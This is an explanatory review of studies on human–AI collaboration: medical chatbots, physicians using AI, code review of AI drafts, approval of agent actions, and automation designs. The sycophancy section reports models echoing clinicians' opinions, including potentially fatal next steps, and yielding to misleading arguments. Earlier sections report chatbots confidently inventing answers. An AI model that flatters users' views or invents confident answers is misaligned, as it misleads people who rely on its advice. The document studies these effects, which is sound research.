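| In the person's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the first step lost about 26 cases in every 100 and the second lost at least 34 more.

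Missing information accounts for part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. Users supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's answer could be. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

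In the second step, participants had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

A chatbot that asks questions, as a doctor does, might reduce the first loss. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study of such a system at one hospital. Physicians watched every conversation and stepped in to correct or supplement up to six of them, but never had to stop one under the study's safety rules. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients gave this chatbot information they would otherwise have left out.

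Developers could easily miss both losses if they test a chatbot on simulated patients. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. They also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

The three models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details. But a co-author of the trial writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of triage with newer versions suggest the same problems remain. That is a reason not to dismiss the result as outdated, though the size of the gap could be quite different now.

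### Physicians with a chatbot

The first major trial with doctors found no clear benefit from using GPT-4. This was surprising because doctors know which symptoms matter and can judge a list of diagnoses, so they should lose less at both steps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

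Goh and colleagues suggested several explanations, including poor prompts and physicians dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial tested none of them. The score of 92% also depended partly on human work, because the researchers had refined the prompt and clinicians had already written a clear summary of each patient. Bean and colleagues' participants first lost information at that summary step.

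GPT-4 was more useful for deciding how to care for a patient. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five cases that required such decisions. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues changed the conversation by instructing GPT-4 to analyse the case separately from the clinician, then set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians worked on the same cases that Goh and colleagues had used. Some read the AI's analysis first, and others answered before seeing it.

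| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the second-opinion group's score on their first answers, before they saw the AI's analysis. Their seven-point gain therefore includes any improvement from reconsidering the case without AI. A second look probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored at least as well.

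The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference that size reliably. But the AI-first group scored about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. In the second-opinion group, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after clinicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, since unaided clinicians and the AI alone scored about the same in both. This is plausible, but their clinicians also had more practice with generative AI. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% of the physicians in the earlier trial.

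### Newer models and working clinics

In a more recent trial, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) asked 101 generalist physicians to write management plans for six patients each, using cases based on real requests from physicians to specialists. They worked on two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 (a 2026 model), and two with any tool they liked. They wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still scored below many AI systems working alone.

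The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, and the public had also lost the most at this step. If the physicians had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations, so complementarity was possible. The physicians averaged only 1.8 exchanges with the chatbot per case, but those who sent more messages did not do better.

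Some of the omissions may be less serious than they look, because the automated grader that scored the plans often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. A physician who writes briefly could lose points for advice she had accepted. Wu and colleagues also report that physicians who used AI did much better than those who didn't. But the physicians chose whether to use it, so this gap may partly reflect differences between the two groups.

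A physician has to settle on one diagnosis, so adding every AI suggestion would be a poor rule. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

All of these physician trials used written cases, so they could not measure how patients fared afterwards. In each case, someone had already questioned and examined the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) notes that good results on such cases had not yet led to measurable benefits in live care. It studies a language-model tool at Penda Health, a network of busy clinics in Nairobi, using follow-up calls to patients and independent physicians' ratings of medical records.

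### Answers in place of "I don't know"

People without a chatbot often admit that they don't know something. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI changes this. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that few texts mention because a language model was likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

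In the first experiment, participants withheld an answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three later experiments also measured whether the answers were correct. Among participants with no money at stake, AI access cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Only one experiment measured confidence, which rose with AI access from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

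One of the later experiments shows how people's answers changed and what happened when they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| Condition | Withheld | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

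Without money at stake, AI access added 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. Thirty of them replaced an "I don't know", and 17 replaced answers that would have been correct. With money at stake, participants consulted the AI less and got more answers right, but they lost an average of six cents per question, compared with half a cent for those without AI. When another experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, people said "I don't know" just as rarely.

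The researchers chose questions that the model gets wrong, so the fall in correct answers does not show how AI affects accuracy in general. On questions that the model usually gets right, the same willingness to follow it would have raised the score. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these six questions correctly, but every newer model the researchers checked failed on the hardest one.

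The experiments used questions picked to make the model fail. They show that people can stop admitting ignorance even when the advice is bad, and that they give up some correct answers too. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know how the questions had been picked, and a person whose chatbot is usually right about films might reasonably expect it to know the colour of a uniform. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what happens when a chatbot fails than of carelessness among users. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

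### Confidence, hedging and agreement

A chatbot's manner may also affect whether people accept its advice. One of Bean and colleagues' participants explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". However, Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer may persuade people because they trust the AI, find it easier to commit once they have an answer, or miss their own doubts when the answer reads so smoothly. Their experiments can't separate these explanations, since they did not compare confident answers with hedged ones.

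Hedging, like a confidence score, shows a user which answers to check only if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The film questions would be a poor test of hedging because almost all of the AI's answers were wrong, so anything that made people distrust it would have improved their scores. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from stated confidence, but few of the experiments behind that finding involved chatbots.

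The evidence is clearer that a user's own opinion changes the advice. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published medical cases to eight models in 21 configurations. Each model answered alone, then again after reading a clinician's diagnoses and proposed next steps, with instructions to do its own analysis.

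When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models became 20.4 percentage points more likely to include it, though some of this increase was copying. When the list left it out, they became 5.4 points less likely on average to include it. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at their highest reasoning settings.

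These simulations show what a clinician would read, but not whether she would accept it. Everett and colleagues found similar echoing in their trial with real clinicians. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. Yet 97% of clinicians in the second-opinion group said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

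An AI's agreement deserves much less weight if the AI has already seen the user's opinion. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis. An AI that hasn't seen her opinion names the same diagnosis in 90% of cases where she is right and 20% where she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence to 91%. A second AI, which has seen her opinion, agrees in 98% of cases where she is right and 80% where she is wrong, so its agreement should raise her confidence only to 74%. If the second AI disagrees, her confidence should fall to 19%, because it contradicts her ten times as often when she is wrong as when she is right.

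If a chatbot changes its answer when a user argues back, that is also poor evidence that the user was right. Lopez and colleagues found that some models changed their answers in response to misleading arguments. In Everett and colleagues' trial, one clinician told the AI that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F did not have a fever, and it correctly withdrew its claim. The clinician could settle the question by checking the temperature against the definition of a fever.

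A doctor who wants an independent opinion can write down her own diagnosis but leave it out of the prompt. She should still include all the symptoms and test results, because leaving them out would repeat the mistake members of the public made. If she has already given her opinion, she can add that she is unsure of it. In three of the models that Lopez and colleagues tested, saying that the clinician was unsure recovered accuracy lost to misleading opinions and kept the benefit of expert ones.

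## Selecting and editing AI-generated drafts and code

A programmer who asks an AI for code usually has no version of her own to compare it with, because writing one would defeat the purpose of asking. She has to judge the AI's version directly, so her work moves from producing code to checking it. The same is true of a loan officer who receives a drafted credit assessment. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, by contrast, can form her own first and compare the two.

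### When checking is cheaper than writing

Suppose a programmer checks a draft, uses it if it is right, and otherwise writes the code herself. She always spends the checking time, and she avoids the writing time only when the draft is right. The draft therefore saves time on average if:

time to check < chance that the draft is right × time to write

If the code would take ten minutes to write and an AI draft has a 30% chance of being right, checking the draft saves time on average only if it takes less than three minutes. If the chance is 90%, the limit rises to nine minutes.

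This rule assumes that she recognises every bad draft. Suppose checking takes two minutes and 70% of drafts are right. If she catches all the bad ones, each task takes her five minutes on average instead of ten. If she misses a third of them, and each missed draft later takes an hour to find and fix, her average goes back up to ten minutes and the AI saves her no time.

Checking AI-generated code takes little effort when a quick test can show whether it works. A programmer can run a sorting function on a few lists and see whether they come out in order, though this checks only the lists she tried. She has to do much more work when she needs to understand how a change affects the rest of a large program. That may be one reason why experiments have found different effects on developers' speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments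 in which AI made developers 21–56% faster on isolated tasks, and another in which experienced open-source developers, using tools from early 2025, were 19% slower.

### Choosing one of ten drafts

An AI system can write ten versions of a function almost as easily as one. If each version independently has a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, but the reviewer still has to recognise a correct one.

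Suppose someone reviews ten AI-generated candidates, of which three are right on average. If she approves 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, she will approve an average of 2.4 right ones and 1.4 wrong ones. If she uses one of the approved candidates at random, it will be right about 63% of the time.

| Candidates | At least one is right | She ends up with a right one |
|---|---|---|
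| 1 | 30% | 24% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% |
| 10 | 97% | 63% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

The first few extra candidates help because the reviewer might otherwise approve none. After about ten, more make almost no difference, because she will nearly always have approved at least one, and 63% of the candidates she approves are right, however many she reads. She may as well stop at the first one she approves, which takes fewer than three readings on average.

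Better checking helps, especially if it removes wrong candidates. With ten candidates, approving 95% of the right ones instead of 80% raises her success rate only to 67%, while approving 10% of the wrong ones instead of 20% raises it to 76%. Running an automatic test before she reads anything raises it to 89% if every right candidate passes and 90% of the wrong ones fail. Better candidates also help. If each had a 50% chance of being right, she would succeed 80% of the time with no change in her checking.

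Candidates from the same model often aren't independent. If the model misunderstands the request, all ten candidates may contain the same mistake. In the extreme case, where all ten are right or all ten are wrong, the chance that at least one is right stays at 30%, the same as for a single candidate. A mistake that looks convincing in one candidate will probably look convincing in the others, and the reviewer may wrongly take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

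MIT has disavowed a well-known paper on how much skill at choosing among AI suggestions matters. In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a PhD student at MIT, attributed much of an AI tool's benefit to scientists' skill at sorting its suggestions. The paper claimed to study a US company with more than 1,000 researchers, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that a confidential review had concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* quotes MIT as having "no confidence in the veracity of the research". Neither the paper nor its disavowal shows whether skill at sorting suggestions matters. The medical chatbot trial by Bean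 and colleagues is a sounder source. Its participants did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the conditions the chatbot suggested.

### What programmers do with a suggestion

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 programmers working on short tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code whenever they paused. Each programmer then watched their recording and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. On average, they spent 22% of the session checking suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code.

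The programmers accepted about a third of the suggestions. They discarded the rest by pressing escape or typing something else. On average, a suggestion was on the screen for about six seconds before they accepted or rejected it, but they often kept checking a suggestion after accepting it.

| What the programmer did | Checking time before accepting | Total checking time | Later edited the code |
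|---|---|---|---|
| Checked, then accepted | 4.0 seconds | 7.0 seconds | 18% |
| Accepted, planning to check later | 3.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds | 53% |

Putting off the check can be sensible. Copilot sometimes suggested code one line at a time, and a line might refer to a function that it had not yet written, so the programmer could not judge the line until she had seen the rest. But when programmers put off a check, they went on to do it immediately afterwards only 53% of the time. The sample contains only 61 deferrals, and the times in seconds are out of date because current agents write whole features instead of single lines. The study is still useful because it shows that programmers sometimes accept code before they finish checking it.

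### Why acceptance rates mislead

Companies can easily count how many suggestions people accept, but the acceptance rate depends on the reviewer as well as the AI, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean the tool has improved. The reviewer with ten candidates approves 38% of what she reads. If she became careless and approved 60% of wrong candidates instead of 20%, her acceptance rate would rise to 66%, but the share of approved candidates that were right would fall from 63% to 36%.

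The acceptance rate also counts code that programmers accept and then rewrite, and it leaves out the time they spend reading suggestions they reject. Mozannar and colleagues suggest measuring how much accepted code remains after, say, ten minutes. This excludes code that programmers quickly rewrite, but it can still count bad code that nobody has looked at again.

A randomised experiment avoids these problems by comparing people who have the tool with people who don't. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three such experiments with 4,867 developers in total. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. People's own impressions are less reliable. Mozannar and colleagues cite a study of 24 programmers who clearly preferred working with Copilot, although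 it did not significantly reduce the time they took.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually submit finished work as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

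By the end, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the earlier 21.2. Not all of this increase came from AI. When the researchers compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

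Reviewers could not keep up. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The total number of pull requests had also grown, so the number without human review rose much faster than these percentages did. For every 100 pull requests before, about 11 had no human review. By the end, there were about 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before. The records don't show whether reviewers who approved without comment had read the code carefully and found nothing wrong or hadn't read it at all.

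Code quality showed no sharp drop. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He et al. describe as essentially flat. The share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

These results are evidence against a sudden large increase in bad code, but only weak evidence that less review did no harm. People revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. A high merge rate is also weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The researchers had no records of failures in use or of how hard the code was to maintain.

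Review had declined for all code at the company, and its data don't support the idea that reviewers scrutinise code less because an AI wrote it. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI software. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI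 were closed without explicit review. These pull requests got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. Projects should want the opposite, because a newcomer who relies on AI may be least able to spot its mistakes.

### From written code to released software

Merged pull requests still have to become released software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to release. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (small recorded changes to code) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

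The researchers explain the shrinking gains with a model in which AI output is useful only after human review. At each stage where the AI produces the work:

usable AI output = the smaller of (AI output) and (output reviewed per hour × hours of review)

If a developer can review three pull requests an hour and has ten hours, she gets 30 usable ones whether her agents write 30 or 300. Her company can raise that limit by giving her more time or better review tools.

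In the model, the output of each stage also has to be combined with human work at the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code was useless without extra human work, and a very high one that code could easily replace the work. At 0.25, even unlimited code can raise the next stage's output only by a factor of:

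(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the supply of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code would raise output by just 26%.

The evidence that the gains shrink is stronger than the evidence that review causes them to shrink. The elasticity was inferred from the shrinking gains, not from measured review time. Releases might also lag because developers bundle more changes into each one, or because they have no more products worth releasing. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use of new apps did not, so a lack of demand may be part of the explanation.

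The doubling of pull requests at one company is therefore compatible with a 30% rise in releases across GitHub. He and colleagues did not measure releases, and Demirer and colleagues also found a large rise in pull requests, 65% from interactive agents alone. The company also avoided the model's limit by merging code that no colleague had reviewed. The model treats such code as worthless, which is too strict, but the company's records can't show how much it was worth.

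### Approving an agent's actions

A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself, so its user can review the work before, during or after each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervised the company's agent, Claude Code, which at the time required them to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Among users overall, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

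Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop checking every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. The data fit that interpretation, but interruptions would also rise because users who no longer approve each action have no other way to stop one. The study also doesn't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

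Asking users to approve every action may protect them less than it seems to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in place of one request. Only 13.6% of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people stop reading when almost every request is harmless.

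The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so real users might be more careful. However, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. That check became the default on several plans in August 2026, so many users no longer have the arrangement measured in February.

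Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual actions. They probably rejected some plans because they had changed their minds, not because the plans contained errors. Still, a plan gives the user one substantial decision when changing course is easy and she knows better than the agent what she wants, while a request to run a single command often gives her little to judge.

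### Editing text and professional work

A reviewer who can edit a draft doesn't need to find one that is entirely right. Editing saves time if checking and correcting the draft takes less time than writing from scratch. This may partly explain why people working with AI did better on creative tasks than on decisions in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

Someone has to check each claim in a prose draft, because prose can't be tested by running it, as code can. Suppose a drafted credit assessment makes 20 factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about a third of such drafts will contain at least one error. A loan officer who needs a minute to check each statement against the file will spend 20 minutes, which is worthwhile if she would have taken 45 to write the assessment. If she only reads it through in three minutes, she will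 appear to save far more time but will have checked little except the style.

Omissions are harder to catch. If the officer has heard that the applicant's employer is about to close and the draft doesn't mention it, the draft's conclusion can be wrong even if every statement in it is correct. She can reduce this risk by listing the main points before reading the draft, which takes much less time than writing her own version.

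A 2023 experiment with consultants became the standard example of how uneven the results of AI-assisted professional work can be. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, who also ran the recruiter experiment, and his colleagues tested how AI affected knowledge workers' productivity and the quality of their work. According to He and colleagues, performance fell on tasks beyond the model's "jagged frontier", the uneven boundary between what it does well and what it does badly. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is no longer a reliable guide to which tasks those are. A consultant still can't tell from a fluent draft which side of the boundary her task is on, but she can find out more by giving the current model a few past assignments whose right answers she knows.

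## Dividing the work between AI and reviewers

In most experiments on AI advice, a reviewer sees a suggestion on every case and makes every final decision. An organisation can instead have the reviewer and the AI judge each case separately, let the AI decide some cases by itself, or use the AI to choose which cases people examine most closely.

| Design | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
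| Advice on every case | Makes a suggestion | Decide every case after reading the suggestion |
| Independent judgments with a tie-breaker | Answers every case, out of the reviewer's sight | One person judges every case, and a second judges those where the first and the AI disagree |
| Selective automation | Decides the cases where it is confident | Decide the rest, with or without seeing a suggestion |
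| Triage or extra reader | Sorts cases by how closely people should look, or adds its own reading | Make every final decision |

These designs differ in how much human time they use as well as in how accurate they are.

### Independent judgments with a tie-breaker

In the tie-breaker design, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person makes the final decision. Berger and colleagues call this a "hybrid confirmation tree". For a question with two possible answers, it works like a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the second person votes only when the vote could change the result.

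Suppose that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent.

| Who is right at first | Share of cases | How often the final answer is right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56% | Always | 56.0% |
| Only the first person | 14% | 70% | 9.8% |
| Only the AI | 24% | 70% | 16.8% |
| Neither | 6% | Never | 0% |

With the same starting accuracies, the tie-breaker design is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 75.4% for the reviewer who saw the AI's advice. The tie-breaker has to be good at the task but doesn't have to tell good advice from bad, which people find difficult.

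The design overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it, so it is more accurate than the AI alone only if two people who agree with each other are right more often than the AI. In this example, both people are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%, so when they agree they are right about 84% of the time. An AI that was right more often than that would be more accurate without the two people.

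A more skilled tie-breaker raises that limit. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, and a senior colleague who was right in 85% of those would bring overall accuracy to 56 + 0.38 × 85, or about 88%. A hospital could therefore give junior doctors the first reading and have its most experienced doctors review only the disagreements.

### How the design did on real judgments

Berger and colleagues compared the tie-breaker design with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets, which contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The tie-breaker design was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.3.

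The gain came from cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| When they disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Advised people did better than the tie-breaker when the AI was wrong, mostly because they tended to keep their own answers whatever the AI suggested. In every 100 cases, the tie-breaker gained about eight correct answers over advised people when the AI was right and lost about four when it was wrong. This advantage would disappear if the errors the tie-breaker added were about twice as serious as the ones it removed.

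People who judge cases separately from the AI can still make the same mistakes it does. A tie-breaker who was right 70% of the time whatever the AI said would have rejected 70% of its wrong answers. The real tie-breakers rejected only 47%, presumably because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult. If the tie-breaker in the worked example were right in 71% of disputes where the AI is right and 47% of those where it is wrong, overall accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 79.6%. That is still about four points better than showing people the AI's advice on every case, but no better than the AI alone. In the real data too, the design sometimes brought accuracy closer to the AI's without matching it.

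Ordinary advice usually did worse than the tie-breaker design, even when it came with explanations. Berger and colleagues compared the design with 16 versions of advice that included explanations or other information, such as the AI's accuracy. It did better than 11 of them, about as well as two and worse than three. The three that beat it all came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If errors were independent, those figures would give the tie-breaker design an accuracy of about 70%, lower than the AI's alone, because it lets people who can barely do the task outvote a good AI.

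The design also takes more human work, because a second person has to judge 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset (the paper's discussion puts the lower end at 20%). For this comparison, Berger and colleagues simulated the design by pairing answers that people had already given without AI. In a real workplace, the first person might take less care because a colleague will settle disagreements, and the second might take more because every case that reaches them is disputed.

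### Which cases to automate

Selective automation uses less human time, but the organisation has to choose which cases to leave to the AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a rule for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false.

Let x be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true. An AI that decides alone answers "true" when x is above 50% and "false" when it is below. Its chance of being right is max(x, 1 − x), the larger of x and 1 − x. If x is 80%, it answers "true" and is right 80% of the time. If x is 24%, it answers "false" and is right 76% of the time.

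V(x) is the chance that a person who sees x gives the right answer. The rule compares the two:

- if V(x) is below max(x, 1 − x), let the AI decide
- if V(x) is above it, leave the decision to the person

An organisation can estimate V(x) by recording how often people are right at each probability the AI displays. It doesn't need to know why they are right or wrong, because V(x) already includes the effects of private information, overconfidence and lack of effort. A perfect reasoner could always copy the AI, so their V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x). If accuracy is the only concern, automation therefore makes sense only because people misuse the advice.

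Agarwal and colleagues estimated V(x) in July 2024 with 1,501 participants in the United States. Each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned a bonus of 35 cents for every correct answer. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They could search the web but GPT-4o had no internet access, so they could find information that it lacked.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Person who sees it is right | AI alone is right | Who should decide |
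|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | Person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | Person |
| 65% | 67% | 65% | Person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

The two accuracies cross at about 33% and 69%. The best policy therefore automates statements rated below 33% or above 69% and leaves the rest, a little under half, to people.

Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. They did better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. A company that looked only at the averages could miss that people helped in the unsure cases.

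### Testing the rule on new people

The estimates of V(x) also predict how accurate other arrangements would be. Agarwal and colleagues tested these predictions in September 2024 on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's assessment | 67.3% | 68.9% |
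| AI decides everything | 73.3% | – |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Selective automation, people don't see the AI's assessment | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Selective automation, people see the AI's exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points. Selective automation with advice beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and advice on every statement by 2.6, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains are modest, but the policy also saves time because people review fewer than half of the statements.

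Two of the predictions were off by more than chance would easily explain. Participants who had seen AI advice on every statement did slightly worse than those in the first stage. Participants without the AI's assessment did slightly better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people. This slightly violates their method's assumption that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability displayed. The violation could be larger in other tasks, so an organisation using the method should test its chosen policy before adopting it.

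The law or an organisation's rules may require a person to make every decision. When participants made every decision, AI advice raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. Those who saw only one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true") were as accurate as those who saw the AI's precise probability.

### Why advice added little

Once the AI decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The advice had helped most on the statements that the AI now decided itself. On the remaining statements, the AI's probability was always near the middle of the scale, and knowing the exact value made little difference. V(x) rises only from 62% to 67% as the displayed probability goes from 50% to 65%.

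Agarwal and colleagues also checked whether software could do better by combining each participant's stated probability with the AI's. The combination would have been right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for selective automation. This suggests that a complicated system for combining one person's opinion with the AI's isn't worth building for this task. The result isn't evidence against the tie-breaker design, which brings in a second person. Participants had seen the AI's probability before giving their own, so their opinions weren't independent of it.

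Participants lost accuracy on the confident cases because they trusted themselves too much. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that perfect reasoning would have raised their accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting only their overconfidence would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting only their view of the AI would have raised it by 0.1.

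Under the same formula used to describe the radiologists, these participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, compared with 0.26 and about 0.9 for the radiologists. An employer of people like the fact-checkers would therefore gain little by persuading them that the AI is good. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and it depends on assumptions about how people form opinions, so it is weaker evidence than the test of the five arrangements.

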